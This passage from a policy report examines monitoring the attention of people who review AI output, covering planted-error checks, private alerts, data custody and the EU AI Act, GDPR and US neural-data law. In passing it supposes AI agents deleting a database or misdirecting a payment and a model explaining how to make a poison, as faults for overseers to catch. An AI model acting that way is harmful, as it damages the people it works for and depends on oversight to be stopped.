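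Labelers can lose work without being dismissed, because a platform can stop offering them tasks. Nearly a third of the people surveyed had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Someone in this position may agree to almost any monitoring, while a lawyer who trains AI for hundreds of dollars an hour on top of a regular job can refuse more easily. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that the workers with the least power tend to be "testing grounds" for more intrusive data collection.

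In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European authorities about Outlier, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI. Scale rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its monitoring practices and that contributors agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). This may or may not be enough in law, but morally, agreement means little unless people can refuse and keep the same work and pay.

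Even a bonus for wearing a sensor puts pressure on people who earn little. An extra $2 an hour would raise the median wage in the survey by 13%. A fairer trial would pay everyone the same and have someone outside management keep the list of participants, so supervisors couldn't treat people who refused as if they had something to hide.

### How recordings could help reviewers

A sensor could warn a reviewer to take a break before they start making mistakes. Scientific American reports that brainwave headbands helped an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. The article gives no comparison group, and falling asleep in a mine is more dangerous than losing concentration at a desk, but miners have something to gain from a reliable warning.

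Recordings can also give reviewers evidence that their employer is asking too much of them. The Croydon tram company, for example, used fatigue data to redesign its schedules. For labelers who have five minutes to check a three-hour video, a record of task lengths and time limits would be better evidence than any brain recording.

The third benefit is protection from blame. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer employed by the contractor Accenture on Google projects, said in the American survey that writers spent about a quarter of the day answering complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its AI tool, not the writers, had introduced the errors, so the writers had to search through old versions of each text. A good log could settle such disputes in minutes. It could also show that the prompt a supervisor saw displayed a command without describing its effects.

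An attention record may not protect a reviewer who missed a fault. It might show that the reviewer studied the faulty page carefully, but it might also show a ten-second lapse that had nothing to do with the missed fault. After an accident, a manager looking for someone to blame will probably find a lapse in almost anyone's recording.

### Who keeps the data

| Design | What the employer sees | Main advantage | Main weakness |
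|---|---|---|---|
| Private alert, no stored data | Nothing | Little risk to pay or privacy | The reviewer can ignore it |
| Record kept by the reviewer | What the reviewer chooses to share | Evidence in a dispute | Pressure to share it |
| Team averages | Results for a group or shift | Can reveal bad schedules | Small teams may identify individuals |
| Individual record kept by the employer | Each person's results | Can prompt a second review | Unfair discipline, leaks and reuse |

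A private alert avoids most of the harms described above, but it would help only some reviewers. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. One said they might not notice they were doing it when busy, and an alert could help someone like that. Another did it knowingly and called it "more of a discipline problem", so they would learn nothing new from an alert.

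Private alerts may also be stressful. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring systems were most strongly linked to stress when they gave workers feedback. Those systems generally served the employer, so the result may not apply to feedback that only the worker sees. Too few studies covered monitoring for workers' own development to show whether it causes less stress. An employer could let each reviewer switch the alerts off and see how many keep them on.

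If reviewers keep their own records, they can use them to ask for a break or challenge a disciplinary decision. But they lose this protection if a manager can demand the record after every mistake, or if people who don't share it get fewer tasks. Team averages are safer if the team is large. If only two people work the night shift, each can work out the other's score from the average, and a manager may be able to guess who is struggling.

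An employer who keeps attention records on individuals can do more with them, such as sending work done during a suspected lapse to a second reviewer. The employer doesn't have to keep the records permanently or tie them to pay to do this. The software could flag the item for a second review without giving the reason, then delete the attention data. The second reviewer would do the same check either way, and the first would have less to fear from a false alarm.

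### Breaks, rotation and enough time

Shorter shifts and regular breaks can reduce fatigue without recording anybody, and they work the same way for people with glasses or coiled hair. But they cost money. A company that gives every reviewer a paid ten-minute break each hour needs 72 people to do the work that 60 would do without breaks, unless the rested reviewers work faster. In the American survey, 63% of respondents wanted paid wellness time but only 11% had it, and 1% had a limit on how long they worked with disturbing material. Kirk suggested moving people to other work at the same pay after six months to a year with such material.

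The airport studies don't point to one ideal schedule, and a fixed break will come too late for some reviewers and too early for others. Letting people stop when they feel tired would help, provided they don't lose pay. But tired people don't always notice that they are tired. A private alert could be a useful addition to scheduled breaks for people who want one.

Rotation gives people a change of task without stopping work. An agent supervisor could spend half an hour on permission prompts and the next half-hour reading finished code. But reviewers have to know how to do both jobs. In the American survey, 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. One worker had become skilled at judging a model's answers before her employer began giving her completely different tasks each day, which made little use of those skills. Rotation of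 that kind could relieve reviewers' boredom but give them work they are new to, and they may miss more faults as a result.

Employers could test these changes by planting errors and comparing whole teams. One team might get hourly breaks, another might rotate between familiar tasks, and a third might get twice as long for each item. With about 1,000 planted errors per team, an employer could detect a difference of roughly five percentage points in the share of errors each team catches, without keeping a score for any individual.

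## What the law allows

European Union law requires effective human oversight of some AI systems, but it restricts the monitoring that might show whether overseers are paying attention. American employers have more freedom, although how much depends on the state and the sensor.

### The duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

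High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date for these duties and 2028 for other high-risk rules.

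Many people who review AI output fall outside these two articles. A labeler who compares chatbot answers is producing training data, not overseeing a system in use, and someone who reviews a coding agent's work usually isn't overseeing a high-risk system. But a recruiter who checks an AI's ranking of job applicants is an overseer in the legal sense.

Neither article requires an employer to measure attention, so a company could rely on training records and planted errors instead. If it used AI to score its overseers' attention, the scoring software would probably be high-risk too, because the Act's list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. Pannini and Benassi (2026) note in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that the Act will require human oversight of such management software from December 2027. The company would then need someone to oversee the attention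 scores.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers companies that sell such systems as well as employers that use them.

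Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies to virtual workplaces and self-employed people, so it covers a contractor who labels data at home. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

In the Commission's view, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which the AI Act defines broadly. The Commission's examples include eye tracking, EEG, heartbeats and typing patterns. The ban doesn't cover software that infers a mood from the content of someone's writing, or a count of the planted errors an overseer catches.

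The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, and not as an emotion. It gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A drowsiness alarm for someone who supervises AI agents at night therefore seems to be outside the ban, whether it uses a camera or EEG.

Recording where someone looks can be legal. The Commission says a university may use eye tracking in an online exam to check whether students are using forbidden material, because the software doesn't infer emotions. By the same reasoning, an employer could record that a reviewer never looked at a certain function.

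Attention is harder to classify. The Commission says a school may not use emotion recognition to infer "the interest and attention of students". It gives measuring employees' boredom as an example of a banned use, and discusses lack of concentration in the same passage. It also cites the IEEE Spectrum report on Emotiv and InnerEye as an example of emotion recognition in the workplace. These examples suggest the Commission would object to an attention score based on gaze or EEG.

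An employer could reply that attention isn't an emotion in ordinary language. The Act's examples are states such as happiness, anger and shame. The passage about students might cover only software that infers attention from a detected emotion, such as interest. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

| What the software reports | Evidence | Likely status under Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|---|
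| Caught 8 of 10 planted errors | Review decisions | Outside the ban |
| Never looked at the function | Gaze | Outside the ban, like the exam software |
| Sleepy | Eyelids or EEG | Outside the ban, as a physical state |
| Inattentive | Gaze or EEG | Unsettled, but the Commission's examples suggest a ban |
| Bored or stressed | Gaze, typing or EEG | Banned unless an exception applies |

A seller might try to avoid the ban by calling a boredom detector a fatigue detector. The Commission warns against doing so by describing emotions as "attitudes", and would probably object to this relabelling too. Even an honest seller may find it hard to show which state its product detects, because signals such as theta activity are ambiguous.

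### Whether checking AI counts as a safety reason

The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, as covering the protection of life and health but not property. An employer therefore couldn't use it to monitor the emotions of someone who stops an AI agent from deleting a database or misdirecting a payment. The employer would have a better case if the person checked drug doses recommended by an AI or supervised an agent that controls a chemical plant. In a similar example, the Commission says an employer may measure stress or boredom when poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as when someone works with dangerous machines or chemicals.

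Red-teamers and labelers are in between. If a red-teamer fails to notice that a model will explain how to make a poison, someone could eventually die, but only after the developer releases the model and another person misuses it. The guidelines don't settle whether such an indirect danger is specific enough.

An employer with a valid safety reason must also show that the monitoring is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Planted errors are an obvious alternative, although they can't detect a three-minute lapse as it happens. The employer would also need safeguards, which could include a written expert opinion on that particular use. It couldn't use the data to assess anyone's performance. The exception might therefore permit a live warning but not a bonus for high scores.

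Private feedback may be legal even without a safety reason. The Commission would let call-centre workers use emotion recognition for their own training if the results never reach the people who make personnel decisions and can't affect the workers' jobs. An alert that only the reviewer sees could meet those conditions. EU countries can still pass stricter laws to protect workers.

### Webcam gaze scores under data-protection law

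Suppose a labeling company in the EU wants to use its employees' webcams to measure how much of each shift they spend looking at their work. Managers would receive a weekly score for each person. Even if the AI Act allows this, the company must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is a weak basis because employees often can't refuse freely. The employment contract is also a weak basis because people can label data without attention scores. A legal duty to oversee AI wouldn't help much either, since Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't require gaze tracking and don't cover most labelers.

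The remaining legal basis is the company's legitimate interests. The company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the workers' rights don't outweigh that interest. Accurate labels are a genuine interest, but the company would struggle to show that it needs gaze data, because it could measure accuracy directly with planted errors, without filming anyone. The scientific evidence matters too, because a score that hardly predicts missed faults can't be necessary for preventing them. At 30 frames a second, a webcam would capture 864,000 images of each labeler in an eight-hour shift.

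The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data, but only when a company uses the data to identify someone. The Commission points out that the AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition. A gaze recording can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act without getting the extra protection under the GDPR. The recording would get that protection if the company added facial recognition to check that the right person was at the desk. Lawmakers are negotiating changes to the GDPR, and a 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU includes a clarification on biometric data.

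Health data gets the same extra protection. A long record of drooping eyelids could count as health data, because it might point to a sleep disorder. The company would then need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law, and both would be hard to establish.

The company would almost certainly have to do a data protection impact assessment before starting. European regulators usually require one when a project has two or more warning signs, such as systematic monitoring, scoring, new technology and people in a weak position, and the gaze project has all four. The company would have to describe the processing, justify it, assess the risks to workers and explain how it would reduce them. If the risk remained high, it would have to consult the data-protection authority before going ahead.

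National law determines how much say workers have. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a right of co-determination over technology that monitors their behaviour or performance, so the company can't introduce it just by informing the council. The Commission says that the AI Act doesn't replace such procedures.

Letting the software cut pay or dismiss people by itself would create another problem, because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. The company could avoid many of these difficulties by processing the video on the labeler's computer and deleting it immediately, as EU rules broadly require for driver monitoring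 in cars.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

A French case gives some idea of how courts judge close monitoring of work. In December 2023 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, partly over data from the scanners its warehouse workers carry. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025 (PPC Land, *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*).

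The court accepted three measures that the CNIL had considered unlawful. The first flagged items that a worker stored within 1.25 seconds of the previous item, which could indicate a mistake. The second recorded when a scanner was inactive for more than ten minutes, and the third recorded inactivity just before and after breaks. The court found that these measures had clear purposes and a limited scope.

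But it agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had not justified keeping all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days. *Employee monitoring*, the European Data Protection Board's summary of the original decision, explains that managers didn't need every detail from the past month to plan shifts or assess and train workers.

Review software could use a measure much like Amazon's 1.25-second flag. If a supervisor approves a long command in less than a second, the software could prompt them to look again, then delete the record once they have. That is much closer to what the court accepted than a continuous gaze score. However, the case concerned barcode scanners, so it doesn't show that a court would accept a camera pointed at someone's face, even briefly.

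### Labelers who work through platforms

Labelers who get their work through an online platform may have stronger protection. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state".

Article 7 is broader than the AI Act's ban. Attention is more clearly a psychological state than an emotion, and the rule isn't limited to biometric data. A platform that inferred boredom from the timing of someone's clicks could break it without using a camera. Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 7 has no safety exception. It separately bars platforms from inferring a worker's state of health, which could make even drowsiness scores risky. Counting planted errors should still be legal, because the count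 describes the work.

The directive covers work performed in the EU, online or in person, wherever the platform has its headquarters. A freelancer in Spain who gets paid tasks through a labeling platform would probably be covered if the platform organises the work and uses automated systems to monitor it or make decisions. The ban on processing psychological data protects genuinely self-employed people too. It doesn't protect a labeler working in Kenya, and an ordinary employee of an outsourcing company probably isn't doing platform work. Whether the directive covers contractors whom an AI developer recruits directly for its own projects is less clear, because a platform, by definition, provides a service to someone else.

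Only four EU countries put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it.

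Ordinary employees may get similar rights later. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that software can comply with privacy law and still impose unreasonable targets. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to ban intrusive surveillance and guarantee independent human review in all sectors. On 30 November they wrote that a vice-president of the European Commission hoped it would adopt the act in early December. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to it.

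### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. New York requires private employers to give written notice before they monitor phone, email and internet use, but not to show that the monitoring is necessary. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to require medical examinations of employees only when these are job-related and consistent with business necessity. It's unclear whether using an EEG headset to score attention would count as one.

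Illinois probably creates the greatest legal risk for webcam monitoring. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of the face, iris and retina. An employer must explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which it can make a condition of employment. Workers can sue without proving harm. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, a worker can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind, so a company that unlawfully scanned 100 labelers could owe between $100,000 and $500,000.

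Gaze software often maps points on the face to find the eyes, which may count as a scan of face geometry under the Illinois law. A company could argue that the law doesn't apply if the data can't identify anyone, and a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in a case against Meta in 2024. The law's list of biometric identifiers doesn't include EEG. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes two bills introduced in the state, SB 2994 and HB 5179, that would regulate neural data and let individuals sue.

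Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont have passed laws on neural data since 2024, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but it was still unsigned when the article was published. Collins (2026) explains in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that most such efforts amend consumer privacy laws. That limits how far they apply at work, because the Colorado and Connecticut privacy laws don't count people acting as employees as consumers.

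California's law protects employees, but JD Supra's *You Read My Mind* notes that employers there don't need consent before they collect neural data. They must give notice, and employees can opt out of some uses. Employees have that right only if the employer uses the data to infer something about them, as it does when it scores their attention.

These neural data laws offer little protection against eye tracking. Montana's excludes information from "downstream physical indicators of neural activity", according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), and pupil size and gaze are probably such indicators. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains that California exempts data inferred from nonneural information. Connecticut's law has no such explicit exemption, but it covers only measurements of the central nervous system.

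Bills aimed at employers could fill some of these gaps. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes California's AB 1883, a 2026 proposal to restrict workplace surveillance tools, including their use of neural data. An earlier California bill, SB 7, would have limited automated decisions about workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

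### UNESCO and China

In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. It also covers data such as eye movements when they're used to infer mental states, so it is broader than most of the American laws. But it isn't binding, so an employee can't sue under it.

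China's Personal Information Protection Law allows employers to process personal data without consent when they need the data to manage staff under lawful workplace rules or a collective agreement. For sensitive data, which includes biometric and health data, employers must have a specific purpose and a real need, take strict protective measures and assess the impact beforehand. The law also requires separate consent for sensitive data, but lawyers disagree about whether this applies when the employer relies on staff management instead of consent.
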